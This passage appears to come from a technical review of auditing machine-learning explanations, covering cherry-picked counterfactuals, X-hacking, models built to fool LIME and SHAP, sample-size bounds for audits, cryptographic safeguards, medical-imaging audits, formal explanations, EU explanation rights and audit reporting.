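Version 1 changes the fewest features, but it reveals that the model uses gender. A provider who has seen the list can instead claim to rank by distance, with income and age rescaled from 0 to 1 and a change of gender or employment counting as 1. Version 3 then ranks first by a small margin, at a distance of √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²), or 1.025. Distance is a standard way to rank counterfactuals, and an auditor who only now learns of the ranking has little reason to object. Hinns and colleagues call this *omittance*, because the provider leaves out part of the procedure that produced the explanation.

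The definition covers only whether the provider followed its ranking, not whether the explanation reveals what matters. A bank could announce that it will suggest only changes that applicants can reasonably make, a respectable policy that rules out gender. If the bank followed this policy, none of its explanations would count as cherry-picked, but Alice still wouldn't learn that her gender affected the decision.

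### How much an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues consider three levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedural access | The provider's stated code, models, methods, random seeds and ranking | Whether the reported explanation ranks first when the auditor repeats the procedure |
| Partial procedural access | Some of these, for example the code without the seeds | Whether the explanation is plausible given the rest |
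| Explanations only | The explanations | Very little, unless the auditor knows a limit on the model |

Even with full access, the auditor sees only what the provider chooses to state. The auditor can reproduce an explanation to confirm that the stated procedure could have produced it, but can't tell whether the provider also ran a different procedure and discarded the results.

Hinns and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records, using a random forest and a counterfactual method called DiCE. The version they used copies values from other people's records, starting with one feature and adding more until the prediction changes. They ran it with ten random seeds (numbers that fix the method's random choices) to get ten candidate explanations per person. Their imaginary provider secretly avoided any candidate that changed sex, relationship or marital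 status.

Repeating the procedure for ten people exposed the deception if the provider claimed to rank by distance, because some of the reported counterfactuals were not the closest. But the same ten cases showed no violations if it claimed to rank by the number of features changed, because candidates often tied. Among 100 people, the auditor would find eight violations. At that rate, ten random cases would contain no violations 43% of the time, and an auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

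Without the seeds, the auditor can only judge whether the explanations look worse than they should. Hinns and colleagues paired 100 DiCE runs that could change any feature with 100 that could not change the sensitive ones, and averaged each run's results over 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run changed *fewer* features on average. DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works, so chance can affect the result more than the restriction does. The results for distance and realism were similarly variable.

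These experiments show that standard quality scores detect cherry-picking poorly, but the experiments don't include a simpler check. An auditor who can run the method without restrictions can count how often sex appears in the counterfactuals. If it appears in 8% of them but in none of the 500 that the provider reported, chance can't plausibly account for the difference. The provider might say that it excluded sex because applicants can't change it, but the auditor would then know what the explanations leave out.

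An auditor who has only the explanations could prove cherry-picking by finding a single better candidate, but could clear the provider only by ruling out every possible candidate. Hinns and colleagues prove that the auditor can't do this without some limit on the models and methods. A known limit can help. Suppose a bank says its model is linear, but in its explanations it tells women to earn more than €50,000 and men to earn less. A linear model can't reverse the effect of income in this way, so the bank's account must be false.

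### Searching among equally accurate models

An analyst can also keep the explanation method fixed and search for a model that gives the desired result. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, tested how easy this is on 23 datasets. On each, they trained an ordinary random forest and found the feature with the highest mean absolute SHAP score. They then looked for an equally or more accurate model in which that feature was not among the top three.

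They first ran standard model-building software for an hour without giving it any information about explanations, then examined the models that beat the random forest. On about a third of the datasets, the feature stayed in the top three for all of these models, and on about another third it dropped out for almost all of them. On heart-disease data, some of the more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of height.

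A search that aimed for both high accuracy and a low SHAP score was much faster. It found a suitable model for 15 of the 23 datasets within an hour, and for 14 of those in under six minutes. The researchers also ran 12-hour searches for the four most important features in each dataset. For 20 of these 92 features, they found no model that was accurate enough and gave the result they wanted.

The search is possible because features share information. Suppose again that everyone in a listed postcode rents and everyone else owns. The hypothetical lender could replace its postcode rule with a rule about renting and still refuse the same 260 people, but the mean absolute SHAP score for postcode would fall from 0.14 to 0. Sharma and colleagues point out that if all the features are independent, credit can't move between them like this without changing the model's accuracy.

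If the lender switches to the renting rule, the zero accurately describes its model, although the same people are still refused loans. The explanation is false if the lender explains the renting rule but keeps using the postcode rule. An analyst would also be wrong to conclude from the zero that postcodes don't matter in lending generally.

The experiment may overstate the problem. A random forest with default settings is often easy to outperform, and Sharma and colleagues calculated SHAP scores from only 100 test cases, so some features may have changed rank by chance. They also present no evidence that anyone has done this in practice.

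One suggested check is for reviewers to build many reasonable models and plot a histogram of the feature's scores. If postcode is among the top three features in 950 of 1,000 models but not in the published one, the reviewer has good reason to ask how the analyst chose the published model. The histogram can't prove misconduct, because an honest analyst who picked one of those models at random would get the unusual result 5% of the time. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI agents reran published empirical research with different defensible choices. In one case, the published sample was the only one of several variants to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. The paper similarly concludes that such patterns "do not establish selective reporting or author intent".

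### Models built to look fair

Many of the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP rely on look nothing like real data. A developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real inputs and behaves fairly on artificial ones. The explanations then describe the fair behaviour, which no real applicant encounters. Unrealistic inputs also caused the example in the section on averaging, where a feature that mattered got a SHAP score of zero.

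In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) took classifiers that used only race or gender and disguised them from both explanation methods, using data about reoffending, violent crime and credit. In the simplest version of the attack, LIME ranked a harmless feature first in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, and SHAP did so in 84% to 100%. The disguised classifiers built to fool SHAP made the same decisions as the originals on only 75% to 91% of real cases.

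A disguise built to fool LIME did not work against SHAP, so using both methods gives some protection. Newer checks may also help. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack and reports that its measure, AXE, always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. In that test, each explanation named a single most important feature, which is simpler than most real cases.

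An auditor can also set the explanations aside and compare the model's decisions on real inputs. One common measure is the demographic parity gap:

gap = (share of group A that the model approves) − (share of group B that the model approves).

The hypothetical lender approves 56% of applicants in listed postcodes and 86% of the others, a gap of −30 percentage points. Hiding the model's use of postcode from LIME or SHAP wouldn't change this gap, though the gap doesn't show which feature caused it. However, a provider that knows it is being audited could answer the auditor's queries with a fairer model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses how vulnerable audits are when the auditor sees only the answers to queries, and proposes a design to prevent manipulation.

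### Checking explanations without access to the model

Customers who don't trust a company could pool their decisions and explanations and look for contradictions. Suppose the lender tells Ana that it refuses everyone who earns less than £30,000 and lives in a listed postcode. This rule covers 12% of applicants, so a pool of 100 people will include about 12 who can test it. If the lender approved any of them, the explanation is wrong.

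Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how large the pool has to be. They treat each explanation as a region around the input and a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. The auditor receives *n* random inputs with their decisions and explanations, but can't choose inputs or query the model any further. Three quantities matter:

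- The *local loss* of an explanation is the share of the population in its region for which the rule disagrees with the model.
- The *explainability loss* is the share of explanations with a local loss of at least *γ*, a threshold that the auditor chooses. This is what the auditor wants to estimate.
- The *locality*, *λ*, is the share of the population covered by the smallest region.

If *ε* is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, then for any auditing method there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time if

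*n* ≤ *c*₀ / (*ε* × *λ*^(1 − *c*₁*ε*)),

where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that succeeds with about

1/*ε*₂² + 1/(*λγ*²*ε*₁²)

inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here *ε*₁ is the tolerance on the threshold and *ε*₂ is the tolerance on the estimated share. The method splits the inputs in two and uses one half to test the explanations given for the other.

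For small tolerances, both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/*λ*. The auditor can test an explanation only with other inputs that fall in its region. If a region covers one person in a million, the auditor needs to sample a million people to expect one from that region.

Regions can easily be this small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres, with a third of the data on each. The model gives one label to the middle sphere and another to the inner and outer ones. A linear rule has a flat boundary, so it can follow the curved spheres only within a small patch. They prove that, for any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation of a ball-shaped region is either wrong for at least a sixth of the data in that region or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of all the data, where *d* is the number of dimensions.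 This limit is a third with 2 dimensions, about 1 in 20,000 with 10, and 1 in 1.16 billion with 20. An audit with 20 dimensions would therefore need on the order of a billion points.

These are worst-case results. The lower bound shows only that some combination of model and explanations will defeat the auditor. For tables with few columns, explanations can cover large regions, as Ana's does, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that such explanations can be audited. They argue that regions are extremely small for images but did not measure this. Their framework also leaves out SHAP, because SHAP scores don't come with a region or a rule. A successful audit may still miss deception, since a rule can match the model perfectly within its region and leave out the feature that matters elsewhere. For example, a truthful rule explaining Ben's refusal would reveal nothing about postcodes.

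### Safeguards

Cherry-picking is hard to detect afterwards, so it is more useful to restrict in advance what the provider can do. Each safeguard in the table leaves some room for manipulation, so auditors should combine them.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the sample, method, settings and ranking in advance | Choosing whichever result looks best | Trying the options in private before declaring a plan |
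| Letting the auditor choose the inputs | Showing only favourable cases | Answering from a different model |
| Releasing every result | Hiding how many explanations looked bad | Leaving out runs that nobody knows about |
| Proving cryptographically how the provider made each explanation | Swapping the model or altering the explanation | Using a misleading model or method from the start |
| Giving the auditor access to the model | Inventing answers to the auditor's queries | Using a different model on the public |

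A plan made in advance has to be detailed. Sharma and colleagues say it should cover the whole range of models and settings the analyst might try. Hinns and colleagues want random seeds drawn from a set agreed beforehand, and limits on computing time stated as a number of steps, because a limit in minutes gives different results on different machines. They also recommend common standards for each industry, so that a bank can't pick whichever ranking suits it.

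An auditor who chooses the inputs can need far fewer queries if the provider explains them truthfully. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows that a single counterfactual is enough to tell whether a linear model uses a feature. The closest input with a different decision always lies in the direction of the model's weights, so a feature that doesn't change must have a weight of zero. This doesn't hold for nonlinear models such as Wachter and colleagues' network, which could still depend on a feature that didn't change. For one decision tree trained on credit data, explanations cut the average number of queries needed to find a dependence from 905 to 54.

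If the provider may be lying, it can be better to ignore the explanations. Some explanations state a rule and the share of cases in which it should hold. The bound that Yadav and colleagues use requires about 18,400 samples to check that share to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. Paired testing needs far fewer samples, since 299 random pairs give a 95% chance of finding a dependence that appears in 1% of pairs. Neither approach works if every answer comes from a model other than the real one, so Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party that answers the auditor's queries.

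Cryptography can prevent a swap without revealing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a bank publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights but keeps them secret. The bank can commit to the explanation method's settings in the same way, or make them public. For each decision, it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer verify that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model without learning anything more about the weights. LIME's altered inputs depend on random numbers, so the bank and the customer each contribute part of the random key to prevent either from steering the result. In tests on small neural networks, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

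The proof guarantees only that the bank followed the procedure. The bank could commit to a model designed to fool LIME and then correctly prove that LIME found nothing wrong. It could also search among equally accurate models before committing to one.

Access to the model solves more of these problems than any other safeguard, because the auditor can choose the explanation method, repeat it with different settings and run interventions. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations often become redundant once the auditor has this access and can test the decisions themselves. The auditor still has to confirm that the company uses the same model on its customers, for example by running it on past applications and comparing its outputs with the decisions the applicants received.

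## Reaching and reporting a finding

An auditor with access to the model can collect several kinds of evidence about one suspected dependence, such as heatmaps, concept scores and edited inputs. How strongly they can word the finding depends on which of the four claims from the first section the evidence supports. The example wordings below are for a case in which an auditor switches the postcode status of 500 of the hypothetical lender's applicants, chosen at random, and 150 decisions flip.

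| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| The dependence exists | One realistic input whose output changes when only the feature changes | "The model depends on postcode for some applicants." |
| Prevalence | The same edit on every input in a random sample | "Switching postcode status changes about 30% of decisions (95% interval: 26% to 34%)." |
| Average effect size | The output under both values of the feature for every input in a random sample | "If everyone lived in a listed postcode, the refusal rate would be about 30 points higher than if nobody did (26 to 34)." |
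| Absence | A check of every relevant combination of inputs, or a proof from the model's structure | "The model does not depend on whether an applicant rents." |

If the auditor switches the renting status of the same 500 people and no decision changes, they can say that renting probably affects the decisions for fewer than 0.6% of applicants, but not that it affects none. An auditor with only heatmaps or concept scores can say that these suggest a dependence. All of these claims apply only to the model version, population and edit that the auditor tested.

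### An audit of skin-cancer classifiers

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection were smartphone apps, DeepDerm and ModelDerm came from academic research, and SIIM-ISIC was a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition. The researchers first tried three kinds of heatmap, but learned little from them except that the classifiers might be using the lesion.

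They then trained generators, which are networks that redraw an image so that a classifier rates it as more benign or more malignant. Training rewarded the generators for producing realistic images, reaching the intended rating and making changes that could be reversed to recover the original. The audit had five steps:

1. Generate a benign and a malignant version of each image for each classifier. The images came from two collections, ISIC (20,260 images taken through a magnifying skin scope) and Fitzpatrick17k (889 ordinary photos).
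2. Keep an image only if, for all five classifiers, its two versions fell on opposite sides of the decision threshold and neither of two dermatologists rejected them for visual flaws. This left 92 ordinary photos, and the researchers used 100 of the magnified images to have a similar number.
3. Show each pair of versions to the two dermatologists separately, in random order, without revealing which version was which or which classifier it came from.
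4. Ask them which version looks more like melanoma, and which attributes differ. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers turned these answers into a list of attributes for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still add new ones.
5. Average the answers for each classifier.

The 192 images gave 960 pairs, or about 24 hours of work for each dermatologist. Both had six years of experience. They were co-authors of the study, so it was important that they didn't know which version was which. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, which applies a similar approach to cancer slides, warns that confirmation bias can lead people who read heatmaps to overestimate a model's performance.

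The score for an attribute in one direction is

score = (readings that note the attribute in that direction) / (all readings),

where a reading is one dermatologist's answer for one pair. Suppose that, in 200 readings, a dermatologist says the lesion is darker in the malignant version 110 times and darker in the benign version 20 times. The scores are 55% and 10%. DeGrave and colleagues would call this attribute predominantly malignant, because one score is more than twice the other.

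For every classifier, the most common difference was a darker lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. The darker version was usually the malignant one, as a dermatologist would expect, except for ModelDerm on magnified images, which its training data didn't include. The dermatologists also noted differences outside the lesion, such as hair, skin texture and a pinker background. In ordinary photos, the second most common difference was darker background skin, which consistently appeared in the malignant version.

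These scores don't measure prevalence. DeGrave and colleagues point out that they also depend on how many images an attribute is relevant to, on the generator's tendencies and on how easily a dermatologist notices the change. The 192 images were selected by screening rather than at random. A generated pair also often differs in several attributes.

The researchers tested colour on its own by shifting the colour of all 20,260 ISIC images and recording how each classifier's output changed. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower melanoma scores and Scanoma gave them higher ones, consistent with the dermatologists' notes. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 for DeepDerm, although the dermatologists had noted a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC (in 42% of pairs). How often people notice an attribute is therefore a poor guide to its effect size. The researchers measured an effect size only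 for colour. No available technique could reliably edit most of the other attributes alone.

The most serious uncertainty is about skin tone. A darker background could mean darker skin, dimmer light or a different camera setting, and the generators can't separate these. If it means darker skin, the classifiers rate darker skin as more likely to be cancerous. Photographing the same lesions under several kinds of lighting would measure the effect of lighting separately.

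### An audit of COVID-19 classifiers

The same group's earlier audit followed a different order. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, first tested classifiers on chest X-rays from other hospitals, then used explanations to find out why the classifiers did badly there, and finally edited X-rays to check the explanations.

Many published classifiers had learned from data that combined COVID-19 cases from one set of sources with healthy or other cases from another, so anything that revealed an X-ray's source also revealed the answer. The researchers trained one set of networks on such data and a second set on data from a single region of Spain. They measured AUC, the probability that a network scores a random COVID-19 case higher than a random X-ray without COVID-19, so guessing gives 0.5. On new X-rays from the sources they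 were trained on, the first set had an AUC of 0.992 and the second 0.995. When each set was tested on the other's dataset, AUC fell to 0.76 and 0.70, respectively.

The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers swapped these letters between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. In the COVID-19 X-ray, no random swap lowered the score more than swapping the letters did, and in the other X-ray only four raised it more. They repeated the test on 20 randomly chosen X-rays with letters or other text, and in all 20, swapping the text had a larger effect than the average random swap.

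DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, notes that groups who built such classifiers had published only one to three heatmaps each. So few were unlikely to expose the problem. The tests at other hospitals showed that the networks relied on something that didn't carry over, and the explanations and edits helped identify it.

However, a good result at another hospital would not have ruled out that the networks relied on shortcuts. In both datasets, men made up a larger share of the COVID-19 cases than of the other cases, and a network can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray. A network that used sex as a clue could therefore still gain some accuracy from it at another hospital. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those created by the way people collect data. Tests on new data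 are probably much better at exposing the second kind.

### When the evidence conflicts

Different kinds of evidence about the same feature can disagree. The table lists likely causes of three common conflicts and a test for each cause.

| Conflict | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A feature has a high attribution, but editing it changes nothing | Another feature takes over | Edit both features together |
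| | The edit failed, or the score moved without crossing the decision threshold | Inspect the edited inputs and record scores as well as decisions |
| | The attribution comes from unrealistic inputs or an unsuitable reference group | Recompute it with realistic inputs and a different reference group |
| The average effect is near zero, but a subgroup shows a large one | Effects in opposite directions cancel | Count the flips in each direction |
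| | The subgroup is too small to move the average | Sample the subgroup separately and report its share of the population |
| | The auditor searched many subgroups and found one by chance | Repeat the test on new inputs from that subgroup |
| Two explanation methods disagree | They answer different questions | Work out what each predicts for a particular edit, then make the edit |
| | One is unstable | Rerun both with different random seeds and settings |
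| | One highlights features that the model doesn't use | Run both on a model that is known not to use the feature |

As an example of the first conflict, suppose a classifier predicts COVID-19 if an X-ray has either a certain letter or a certain shoulder position, and one X-ray has both. If the reference group consists of X-rays with neither, SHAP gives each cue half the credit. Removing only the letter or moving only the shoulders doesn't change the prediction, but doing both reverses it. The auditor can report a dependence on the letter if the audit population includes X-rays with the letter but not the shoulder position.

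Something similar may have happened in the COVID-19 audit. The researchers retrained their networks on only the central 75% of each X-ray to remove the letters, but performance at other hospitals did not improve. DeGrave thinks the networks probably switched to other shortcuts. Training on X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 from the same hospitals and period worked better, raising AUC on outside data from 0.70 to 0.80 with about a twentieth as many images.

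For the second conflict, suppose a feature raises approval by 20 points for 10% of applicants and lowers it by 2 points for the rest. The average effect is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 2, or only 0.2 points. The auditor should report the subgroup's result, but only after confirming it on new applicants, in case it arose by chance.

Explanation methods sometimes seem to disagree when their results are compatible. In the skin-cancer audit, the heatmaps marked the lesion while the generated images showed changes in its colour, and both can be right.

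Two versions of the generator did contradict each other. DeGrave and colleagues trained a classifier on images with no red dots, so it was unlikely to depend on them. They then added a red dot to every melanoma image in the data used to train the generators. The original version altered the dot, which would have suggested that the classifier used it. That version had learned to imitate real images with the target rating, so it also copied features that tended to accompany that rating. The revised version did not change the dot, so this test favours the revised version.

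If no test settles a conflict, the auditor should report both results and make only the claim that both allow.

### Proving a general claim

For some models, an auditor can prove a general claim instead of estimating it from a sample. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study two kinds of explanation that make this possible:

- A *sufficient reason* is a set of features that settles the prediction. It is local if fixing those features at one input's values guarantees that input's prediction, whatever the other features are. It is global if this holds for every input.
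- A *contrastive reason* is a set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction. It is local if this is possible for one input, and global if it is possible for every input.

Income and postcode are a local sufficient reason for Ana's refusal, but the only global sufficient reason for the lender's rule also includes debt. Any two of these three features form a global contrastive reason, because changing them can reverse the decision for any applicant.

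The smallest global sufficient reason contains exactly the features that are not redundant. Proving that a feature is outside it therefore proves that the model doesn't depend on that feature. This strict version often includes nearly every feature, so there is also a looser version for a chosen level *δ*:

the average, over inputs *x*, of P(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) when *z* matches *x* on the set) ≥ *δ*,

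where *z* is a second random input. This is the matching measure from the first section. The table gives its value for the lender.

| Features matched | Chance of the same decision |
|---|---|
| Income, postcode and debt | 100% |
| Income and debt | 86% |
| Postcode and debt | 82% |
| Income and postcode | 78% |
| Debt | 77% |
| Postcode | 66% |
| Income | 63% |

Bassan and colleagues' algorithm starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers the measure least. It stops when any further removal would take the measure below *δ*. At *δ* = 80%, it removes postcode and keeps income and debt. Postcode and debt would also qualify, so the answer isn't unique. Removing postcode doesn't show that the lender ignores it, since only a level of 100% can support that claim.

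The algorithm is reliable because matching on an extra feature never lowers the global measure, but it can lower the measure for a single case. For example, a random applicant has a 26% chance of being refused, as Ana was, but one with low debt like hers has only a 12% chance. The same search can therefore stop at a larger set than necessary when it is used to find a local explanation.

This difference also affects how hard the problems are. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No such algorithm is known for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists think none exists. The table shows how hard it is to find a reason from which no feature can be removed.

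| Model and data | Global reason | Local reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with independent features (sufficient reasons) | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Neural network or tree ensemble on a fixed dataset (both kinds) | Polynomial time | NP-hard |

Finding the smallest possible reason is harder still. For a fixed dataset with independent features, Bassan and colleagues can find a global reason whose size is guaranteed to be within a constant factor of the smallest. They prove that no efficient algorithm can give any such guarantee for local reasons, even with a single data point, unless every NP problem has a polynomial-time solution.

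For a decision tree, the proof can cover every possible combination of feature values. For a neural network, the efficient method covers only the fixed dataset, so a claim about a wider population still requires sampling. Even the result for the dataset can be trivial. If no two applicants have the same income, each applicant matches only themselves on income, so income alone scores 100%. Grouping incomes into bands avoids this.

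### Legal rights to an explanation

EU law gives people the right to an explanation of some automated decisions about them. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a person can ask for meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice suggested that a company might satisfy such a request by explaining how different personal data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on many high-risk systems, including credit scoring. It entitles the person affected to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

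Neither right lets the person run the model or see a random sample of decisions about other people, so the person cannot use either one to learn how common a dependence is. Even if 100 rejected applicants pooled their explanations, those applicants would not be a random sample of all applicants. Regulators are better able to find this out because the AI Act gives them powers to inspect high-risk systems.

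*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the main deadline for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main requirements for these systems, so it is less clear whether people can use it before then. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act will take full effect in 2028.

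### What to put in the report

Another auditor should be able to repeat the audit from its report. The *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies* asks medical researchers for selection criteria that an outsider can reproduce, and for details such as annotators' experience and how well they agreed. A report on what a model depends on should include:

- the exact model version and the kind of access the auditor had
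- the audit population, the sampling method and the number of inputs left after each exclusion
- the explanation method, with its settings, random seeds, reference data and any known detection and false-alarm rates
- every dependence the auditor tested, including those that failed, and whether they suspected it before seeing the results
- the edits, the checks on them and the control, such as reruns, paraphrases or random patches
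- the number of outputs that changed in each direction, with confidence intervals
- the annotators' instructions, experience and agreement, and what the auditor hid from them
- any results that conflict with the conclusion
- the code and data, or a way to obtain them

Agreement between annotators needs a correction for chance. Suppose two dermatologists each note hair in 10% of pairs and agree about 90% of pairs. If their answers were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Cohen's kappa is

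*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

If the auditor converts a model to run in different software, the report should also show how closely the copy matches the original. DeGrave and colleagues ran 1,000 images through both versions of Scanoma and found a correlation of 0.99 between their outputs. They published their code and trained generators but could not redistribute the apps' models. An auditor in that position can publish a checksum, a short code computed from the model file, so that others can confirm they are testing the same model.
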